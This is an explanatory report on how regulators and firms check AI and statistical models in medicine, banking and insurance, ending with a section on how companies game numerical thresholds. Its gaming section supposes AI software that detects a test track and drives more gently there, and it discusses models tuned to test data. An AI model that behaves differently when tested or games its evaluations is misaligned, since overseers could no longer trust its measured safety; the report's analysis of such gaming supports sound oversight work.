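Like sepsis models, retinopathy systems can perform very differently from one test site to another. In 2021, Aaron Lee, an ophthalmologist, and colleagues tested seven commercial systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, although the five companies that supplied the systems had presumably seen better results in their own tests. IDx-DR was also less accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a standard set of images, and Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to less skilled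 photographers and a tougher reference standard.

### Recalls, missing validation and drift

Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for failures across the American market by matching 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Companies made 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for other factors, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

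The association is plausible, but it does not prove that validation prevents failures, because companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. The share of early recalls is probably somewhat too high, since devices cleared in 2023 had not been on the market long enough for a late recall. Recalls also miss problems that companies fix quietly in software updates. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study suggests this may reflect pressure from investors to launch early, but larger sales could also bring more faults to light. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

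Public summaries of AI devices often report no clinical validation. Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 903 devices for *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Only 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated explicitly that the company had not done one. Of the reported studies, 8% were prospective and 2% randomised. Some companies may have given the FDA evidence that the summaries leave out, but hospitals choosing a product cannot see it.

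A well-validated model can get worse after approval if patients, equipment or clinical habits change, a problem researchers call drift. Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using data from about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Differences in patients, laboratory tests and type of hospital were large enough to harm its predictions. Retraining the model whenever a monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

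Hospitals can't rely on accuracy alone to warn them that the images a model receives have changed. Kore and colleagues (2024) found that when COVID-19 arrived, the measured performance of a chest X-ray model barely moved, while a method that examined the images themselves detected the change. Tracking accuracy also requires somebody to establish the right diagnosis for each patient, which may take months. Hospitals can check incoming images for shifts every day and get an earlier warning, although many shifts turn out to be harmless.

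The official reporting system does little to detect gradual declines in performance. A nurse can report a pump that stops, but staff are unlikely to notice when software that used to miss 13 cancers in 100 begins to miss 18. Babic and colleagues (2025) counted 943 reports of malfunctions or injuries for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products.

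### The FDA asks how to measure performance in use

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in real use. The agency's bulletin traces the request to an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the questions covered which performance measures to use and over what period, how to monitor devices after deployment, and when human experts should review their output. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

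The request created no duties, and the FDA described it as neither draft nor final guidance. A company with a 510(k) clearance must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but generally does not have to keep measuring the device's sensitivity. Lee, Kramer and colleagues propose a stronger alternative, in which clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The Epic model did not need a clearance, but this approach would have suited it well, since one hospital found the model's problem using records it already held.

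### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which AI starts work under full supervision and is supervised less as its record grows. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for one company for up to a year at a time. Its first medical agreement, signed with the company Doctronic in October 2025, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for common drugs. The contract appears as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

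The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

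The contract lists benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark for any of them. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that every refill needs clinical judgement and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It has since tightened the terms. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and the office has removed two drugs, including one for heart rhythm.

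*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October 2026, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. The acne system, from Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions from a short list of creams and gels. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions afterwards up to the 500th. This agreement does set numerical thresholds, requiring the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and to miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription.

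The table shows what these numbers of patients can detect if reviewers recognise every serious error they see.

| Patients reviewed | Highest error rate still possible after no errors (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 1 in 34 | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1 in 84 | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, both stages) | 1 in 167 | 39% |
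| 1,250 (Doctronic, both stages) | 1 in 418 | 71% |

The early stages can therefore catch a system that is often wrong, but they will probably miss a dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, diabetes drugs and antidepressants, for which an error could kill somebody. Later sampling finds such errors only slowly. If the system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes two serious errors, a 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the errors.

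Requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs is an improvement, since the original 250 patients were spread over about 190 drugs. But a group can still combine drugs with quite different risks. For example, Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a powerful anticoagulant.

Few patients trigger a hard stop, so the rule against missing one is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first several hundred acne patients should have been blocked and the system blocked all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The state could estimate that rate more precisely by testing the system on hundreds of invented patients who should be blocked. The independent auditors it plans to have stress-test the safeguards may do this.

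Agreement with physicians has another weakness as a measure of safety, because the physician usually sees only what the AI has collected. For example, a patient may not know that their kidneys have begun to fail, which can make the diabetes drug metformin dangerous. If the AI approves the renewal and the physician agrees after reading the same conversation, the agreement rate rises even though the approval was a mistake. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026), which would let the reviewer catch this kind of error. Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation they have already seen, so a fairer test would have them decide before they see the AI's answer.

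Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. Linking renewals to hospital and pharmacy records would reveal more, especially if the state compared the patients with similar people whose doctors renewed the same drugs. The company also plans to keep improving its system, so unless the state restarts the count after each major update, physicians may not have reviewed the version that eventually works with little supervision.

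## How must banks and insurers show that their AI models are sound?

A bank can usually start using an AI model, such as credit-scoring software, without the kind of prior review that the FDA gives a diagnostic device. The bank does its own checks, and supervisors may later examine how well it did them. The main exception is models used to set the bank's own capital requirement, which need a supervisor's approval. Those that model trading losses must also undergo a numerical test that dates from 1996.

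### Checking a model under SR 11-7

Model risk management is the set of controls a financial firm uses to validate, limit and monitor its models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described it in a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. Validation meant checking that the model's concept was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had no stake in it, and had enough influence to get it changed.

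A lender might use machine learning to predict which borrowers will default within a year. To check the concept, a validator asks why the developers chose their data and whether the predictions make sense. For example, the predicted risk should not fall if an applicant's debts rise and nothing else changes. A machine-learning model has no short formula to read, so the validator may use software that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

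Monitoring can start before any borrower has defaulted. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares today's applicants with those on whom the developers built the model:

PSI = Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>i</sub>) ln(*a*<sub>i</sub> / *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the original applicants in score band *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the share now. By convention, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. Suppose the riskiest, middle and safest bands originally held 20%, 60% and 20% of applicants, and now hold 30%, 55% and 15%. The riskiest band's share has grown by half, but the index is only 0.06, so a lender following the convention would do nothing.

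Outcomes analysis has to wait for the loans to mature. If the model predicts that 4% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the lender should expect about 400 defaults, and chance alone would push the number above 440 only about 2% of the time. The 2% figure holds only if borrowers default independently. A recession hits many of them at once, so 480 defaults could be the result of a faulty model or a weak economy. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

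SR 11-7 set no pass mark for any of this. Each bank chose its own thresholds and had to defend them to examiners.

### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew SR 11-7. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge. It puts more weight on a model's "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than record that the model exists and watch for changes. The new guidance also drops SR 11-7's expectation that banks review every model at least once a year, and lets the timing vary.

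The revision suits machine learning in that validators can use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models when a model has no theory to evaluate. The guidance also applies to models a bank buys, even if the vendor won't disclose the code or the training data.

However, its scope is narrower than before. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The default model described above would still be covered. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

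The agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of model risk. An examiner therefore seems unable to fault a bank merely for skipping an independent validation, but could intervene if an unvalidated model had led to reckless lending. This moves some of the burden of proof from the bank to the examiner.

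Lawyers and commentators differ on how much will change in practice. Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* describes the new approach as more principles-based. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI, regardless of what the new guidance omits.

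### Britain, Singapore and American insurers

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own version, SS1/23, in force since May 2024. It covers banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. Its five principles concern identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the limits a bank places on models with known weaknesses. A named senior manager is responsible for the framework. SS1/23 is also broader than the new American text, because banks should consider applying it to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. The same principles apply to AI models, with extra attention to models that recalibrate themselves, since many small automatic changes can add up to a large one.

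The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects British customers, has chosen not to write separate AI rules. It relies largely on the Consumer Duty of 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and monitor the results for different groups. A lender might submit its refusals, complaints and arrears for each group, but the Duty does not set a maximum number of complaints. Firms told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that they were unsure how the FCA's consumer protection rules apply to AI, and in January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to explain this by the end of the year.

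Singapore has instead written guidelines specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to every financial institution and every type of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms must make clear who is accountable for AI risks and manage those risks from development to retirement, with more effort where the risk is greater. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are also accountable for AI that another company develops or operates. This matters because a bank may know very little about how a language model it has bought works.

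The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on life cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes the contents of the November 2025 draft as high-level expectations, and Fintech News Singapore reports that the chairman of MAS called the approach principles-based.

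American states supervise insurers, mostly through laws that predate AI. In December 2023 their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin that about half the states have since issued in some form. An insurer must have a written programme for its AI systems, and its decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for errors and bias but sets no limit for either, and it says that a state may ask for the results.

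Colorado has gone further towards setting a numerical threshold. In 2023 its insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers that use outside data, such as credit records or shopping habits. The insurer would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates between racial groups after allowing for certain legitimate factors. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, it would have to find out which data were responsible. New York's 2024 guidance lists several fairness measures that insurers could use, but sets no threshold for them.

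| Standard | What the firm has to show | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Validation and monitoring that suit each model's importance | The bank |
| Britain's SS1/23 | A list of models, independent validation, a responsible senior manager | The bank |
| Britain's Consumer Duty | Good outcomes for retail customers | Nobody in advance; the FCA judges |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Accountability and controls throughout the system's life | The firm |
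| NAIC model bulletin | A written programme for AI and no unfair discrimination | The insurer, subject to state law |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Approval gaps between racial groups | The regulator, at five percentage points |

Most of these standards therefore result in numerical thresholds, but each firm chooses its own. A supervisor can compare a firm's threshold with those of similar firms, though it may be hard to tell whether an unusually loose one reflects a different business or a weak model. Supervisors who trust a firm's own judgement can also miss serious problems, as Britain's did before the 2008 financial crisis.

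### The Basel backtest

International rules are much more exact about models of trading losses. Each day, a bank estimates its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and the bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for national authorities to adopt, divides the count into a green zone (0 to 4), a yellow zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more).

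If the model is correct and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>250−*k*</sup>,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days from 250. Adding up the results for 0 to 4 gives 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck. The same formula shows how a model would fare if its losses exceeded the estimate more often than they should.

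| Days the estimate really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If the green zone allowed up to six exceptions, a correct model would leave it just 1.4% of the time, but the 98% model would stay in it 76% of the time. More data would reduce both errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 98% model, while wrongly failing a correct one no more than 5% of the time, a supervisor would need roughly 900 trading days of data, and by then the bank would probably have changed the model.

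A bank's zone affects how much capital it must hold. Under the original rules, a bank multiplies its average value at risk by at least 3, rising to 4 in the red zone. If the average is $100 million, five exceptions raise the requirement from $300 million to $340 million, and ten raise it to $400 million. The Committee's newer standard keeps the three zones but uses smaller multipliers and a different measure of loss. Countries are introducing it at different speeds.

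Even here, supervisors use judgement. In the yellow zone, they consider whether the exceptions came from a flaw in the model, a sudden change in the markets or chance. During the pandemic, EU law let them disregard exceptions that did not come from a flaw in the model.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size and timing. A loss one dollar above the estimate counts the same as a loss ten times the estimate. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile, while five spread over the year could easily be luck. Either pattern puts the bank in the yellow zone. The test cannot show why a model works. Banks have sometimes manipulated their risk models to report lower figures.

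The backtest would work the same way for a machine-learning model, since it needs only the estimates and the losses. It is practical because trading produces a result every day. A model that predicts mortgage defaults over one year can be checked against the result for each borrower, but all those borrowers live through the same economy. Ten years of lending may include only one recession, even if the bank has made millions of loans.

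### Fairness ratios in lending

A lender using an accurate credit model can still refuse some groups far more often than others. American lenders often measure this with the adverse impact ratio, which divides the approval rate of one group by that of the most favoured group. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 230 of 500 Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 46%, so the ratio is 0.77.

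Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so this lender would fail. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 in their guidelines on hiring tests. It was never binding for credit, and even in hiring it does not settle a case. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may show that its test is related to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still lose if the difference between groups is both statistically and practically significant. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices described the rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

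The ratio also depends heavily on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 9,500 of 10,000 applicants in one group and 9,000 of 10,000 in another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95, well above the threshold. But the lender refuses the second group twice as often, a difference far too large to be chance. With small numbers, the ratio can fall below the threshold even when the difference could be chance. If the lender approves five of ten applicants in one group and three of ten in another, the ratio is 0.6, although the groups differ by only two approvals.

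A lender can pass the four-fifths test and still charge one group higher interest or give it lower credit limits. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied because the advertising did not reach them, and it does not measure who repays. If one group defaults more often because its members have lower incomes, an accurate model will tend to approve fewer of them. A model that underestimates that group's ability to repay can produce the same ratio. To distinguish the two cases, the lender would have to compare predicted and actual defaults within each group.

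The ratio is difficult to measure. American law requires mortgage lenders to collect information on race but generally forbids other lenders from asking for it. Those other lenders therefore estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, which can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Legal disputes over discrimination in credit have usually been about whether a lender's policy is justified rather than whether it meets a numerical ratio. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender whose neutral policy harms a protected group must show a legitimate business need, and may still lose if another policy would meet that need with less harm. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Federal fair-lending policy has since moved away from the doctrine, although some states still enforce it. Indirect discrimination under British and EU law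 also depends on whether the disadvantage is justified, and neither sets a general ratio.

Machine learning makes it much easier to search for a less harmful policy. A lender can train hundreds of versions of a model and look for one that predicts defaults almost as well with a smaller gap. If one version raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.84 and lost almost no accuracy, the lender would struggle to justify keeping the original. Using the ratio to compare models seems better than using it as a pass mark, because a lender at 0.81 would still have a reason to look for improvements.

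### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Developers of high-risk credit and insurance systems have the same duties as makers of high-risk medical AI systems, and the Act again sets no figure for accuracy.

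The developer of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and declares the result, whereas an outside body must check most diagnostic software. A bank that builds its own system therefore certifies that system itself, although banking supervisors can look at it later. Before using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. An applicant the bank refuses can ask for an explanation of the part the system played in the decision.

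The Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they need it to detect and correct bias and if they apply strict safeguards. European lenders could then measure gaps between groups that American lenders have to estimate. But the Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap, so two lenders could measure the same gap and draw different conclusions.

A bank can meet some of the EU AI Act's duties through the governance rules that already apply to it. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking law. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

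### What supervisors ask, and what they have found

American regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that questions from the Federal Reserve and two other regulators included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used AI agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

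These questions are mostly about security and control, so a bank could answer all of them well and still have a credit model that predicts badly. In August, the OCC and the FDIC also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That may leave examiners less time to review models that treat customers unfairly but don't threaten the bank's finances.

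Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the states' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners to use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, nearly all of which are below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. For insurers, the NAIC has been piloting a common set of questions in a dozen states in 2026. The questions cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, and which data its riskiest systems use.

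Much less is public about what examiners find, because American law keeps bank examination reports confidential. Some evidence comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. A validator at such a firm would have trouble checking whether the model was conceptually sound. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office examined the supervisors and found that the guidance on model risk for credit unions was too limited in scope and detail.

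Enforcement cases give more detail about individual models. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million. According to the state, Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and the company had not tested its models for this kind of effect. A basic fairness test would probably have exposed the problem. One settlement cannot show how common such failures are, and examiners will find little evidence of them at a lender that never runs the test.

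### Testing AI that has no single correct answer

A backtest compares a prediction with a result. If a bank uses a language model to summarise complaints, there is no single correct result to compare each summary with, because many different summaries could be good. The model may also summarise the same complaint differently each time.

The OCC addressed such systems in November 2026, seven months after the new model guidance left them out. The OCC (2026) calls them "super intelligence", following an executive order, though the term covers what officials previously called AI. Its framework gives examiners sixteen areas to consider, from a system's permitted uses to how the bank would recover if the system failed. Examiners should judge a system more by its possible consequences than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated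 model that only helps draft internal documents.

The OCC's framework sets no general pass mark. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that measures and thresholds may vary with each use, and that monitoring may cover rare harmful events as well as average performance. The framework also creates no new expectations for banks. More formal guidance could follow, since the three federal agencies have announced plans to ask for information on how banks manage AI model risks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

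A bank can still measure part of the problem. It could list serious errors, such as inventing a fact, misstating an amount of money or omitting that the customer is ill. Two reviewers could then check 300 summaries against the list. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three implies a true error rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A bank with 10,000 complaints a month could still produce up to about 100 summaries with serious errors each month.

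The bank should also run each test complaint several times. If the model leaves out the illness in one run out of 20, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as serious, so the bank needs to measure how often this happens. It could use a second AI model to grade many more summaries, but it needs to check that model's grades against human judgement. When the supplier updates the language model, the bank has to repeat the tests.

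Industry groups have started to fill in this kind of detail. In March 2026 the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook of safeguards for generative AI, whose examples include summarising text and writing code, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. AI agents may need more guidance, and MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

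Agents are in some ways easier to measure than summaries, because their actions leave records. A bank can count the payments an agent made above its limit, or the accounts it opened without permission, and set the acceptable number at zero. It can also enforce the limit in the payment system, so that the agent's mistakes matter less. Having a person approve each payment is a weaker safeguard when there are many payments. Someone who approves 500 payments an hour has about seven seconds for each, and an examiner can't tell how rushed the reviews were from a record showing only that a person approved every payment.

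## How do companies game numerical thresholds?

A company games a numerical threshold when it finds a cheaper way to reach the number required for approval than making its product safer. The product then passes the measurement without delivering the safety the regulator wanted. Some gaming is fraud, but much of it is legal, and developers of machine-learning systems can do it without noticing.

A driverless-car company that has to pass a track test with a pedestrian dummy, or stay below a crash-rate limit, could game the requirement in any of five ways.

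| Mechanism | What the company might do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the test | Train the software on the test's own dummy and parked van | Vary the test and keep the details secret |
| Detecting the test | Make the software drive more gently when it recognises the track | Measure ordinary driving |
| Choosing what is counted | Move the cars to easier roads | Fix the definitions and use independent data |
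| Shifting harm to what nobody measures | Stop whenever the car is unsure, even in front of a fire engine | Measure more kinds of harm |
| Misreporting | Leave injuries out of the report | Audits and penalties |

### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who studied why targets for the money supply failed to control British inflation. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports his observation that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when officials start using it for control. People change what they do once they know somebody will use the data to control them.

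Suppose there are 100 models of driverless car, 50 safe and 50 dangerous. In a track test that doesn't affect approval, 45 of the safe models and 10 of the dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has an 82% chance of being safe. The regulator then makes the test a condition of approval. Five safe models had failed, and their makers adjust them until they pass. The makers of 30 dangerous models also get them to pass, by training the software on the test's dummy without making it better at noticing real pedestrians. Now 90 models pass, but only 56% of them are safe, which is barely better than picking a model at random. The rise in the pass rate from 55% to 90% could still be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

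How much a company games depends on what it stands to gain. Reynaert and Sallee (2016), in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, model a carmaker that can lower its official fuel rating by improving the car or by gaming the test. If buyers see through the gaming, the carmaker continues until

*h*′(*g*) = *λD*.

Here *g* is the amount by which gaming lowers the rating, and *h*′(*g*) is the cost of lowering it by one more unit. *D* is the number of cars sold, and *λ* is how much the company saves per car when its rating falls by one unit. If a one-unit fall saves €50 per car and the company sells 200,000 cars, it will spend up to €10 million to lower the rating by one more unit through gaming. A tighter limit raises *λ*, so it normally produces more gaming as well as more genuine improvement. The model assumes that a company pays for a trick once, however many cars it sells, as is also true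 of software.

Regulators can make gaming worse by the way they set the target. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so factory managers avoided beating it by much. A crash-rate limit that fell whenever fleets did well would give companies a similar reason to hold back on safety improvements. But if the limit never changes, a fleet that is comfortably below it can cut costs and let its safety slip.

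### Tuning to the test

Carmakers across the European industry tuned their cars for the test that produced official fuel ratings. In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and several countries soon tied their car taxes to the same ratings. In the laboratory test, a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Carmakers paid the test facilities and had considerable freedom in preparing the car. Reynaert and Sallee cite media and industry accounts that carmakers removed mirrors and optional equipment, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres.

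Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption ratings with the fuel bought by 266,616 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars, in 24 million fill-ups. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel than their ratings, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured improvement was false.

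A gap alone doesn't prove gaming, because few people drive as gently as the test requires. But the gap grew just as the rules arrived, and at all ten of the brands with the most data. It also remained when Reynaert and Sallee compared successive versions of the same model and allowed for when people were driving. The trend can't be explained by people driving less carefully when their cars use less fuel, because diesel cars are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, yet the difference between their gaps was too small.

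Car buyers can gain when carmakers game fuel-economy rules, so they have little reason to complain. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) simulates a market where a rule requires 5% better fuel economy. In the simulation, gaming left buyers about €200 per car better off, because carmakers avoided expensive improvements and charged less. Buyers gained under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the false ratings. The climate damage fell mostly on other people. Safety thresholds could have the same weakness, since passengers may welcome a cheaper robotaxi while pedestrians bear the extra risk.

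In 2017 the EU began to replace the laboratory test with a longer and more realistic one, and it later required new cars to record their own fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their ratings, while plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their ratings. The new test seems to have closed much of the gap for petrol and diesel cars. But the improvement may not last, because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found in 2024 that the gap in Germany under the new test had grown from about 8% for 2018 cars to 14% for 2022 cars.

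AI developers can tune a model to a test by accident. If test cases get into the training data, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. Medical developers can make a subtler mistake by putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found various kinds of data leakage in 294 papers, often with inflated results.

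New test cases can reveal the problem. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match a public set that developers of language models had used for years. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets. A public test may still give an accurate score, but a regulator cannot confirm this without a private test.

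Even a secret test becomes less reliable if a company can retake it. Suppose a diagnostic system must detect at least 85% of 200 diseased patients, but its true sensitivity is only 80%, so it has less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 versions that are no better but make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 60%. A regulator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by using new patients each time. The IDx-DR trial ruled out this kind of retaking by locking the software.

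### Detecting the test

In the 1990s, American makers of truck engines had to pass an emissions test that simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. At highway speeds, the engines' computers switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that seven companies had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the standard level. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the excess emissions at more than a million tons and reports that they may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

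The companies settled in 1998 but denied breaking the law. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports their claim that the agency had known about the test. Engines need different settings for different conditions, so it can be hard to tell when a legitimate setting becomes a "defeat device", the legal term for a way of switching off emission controls outside the test.

Volkswagen's case was much clearer. For nearly seven years, software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests, partly from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The regulators' own tests did not expose this. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains that the cheating was discovered after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test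 two Volkswagens on the road.

Europe responded by making on-road measurement part of type approval. Since September 2017, new diesel models have had to carry a portable analyser during a test on public roads. The on-road limit for nitrogen oxides was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later cut it to 1.43 times. Even the initial limit was far below what the ICCT had found in 2014, when modern diesels emitted about seven times the laboratory limit on the road. In roadside measurements in several European cities, diesels that passed the on-road test have since emitted much less than those approved shortly before it was introduced. On-road testing therefore worked, although it leaves out some conditions, such as extreme cold, in which emissions can be higher.

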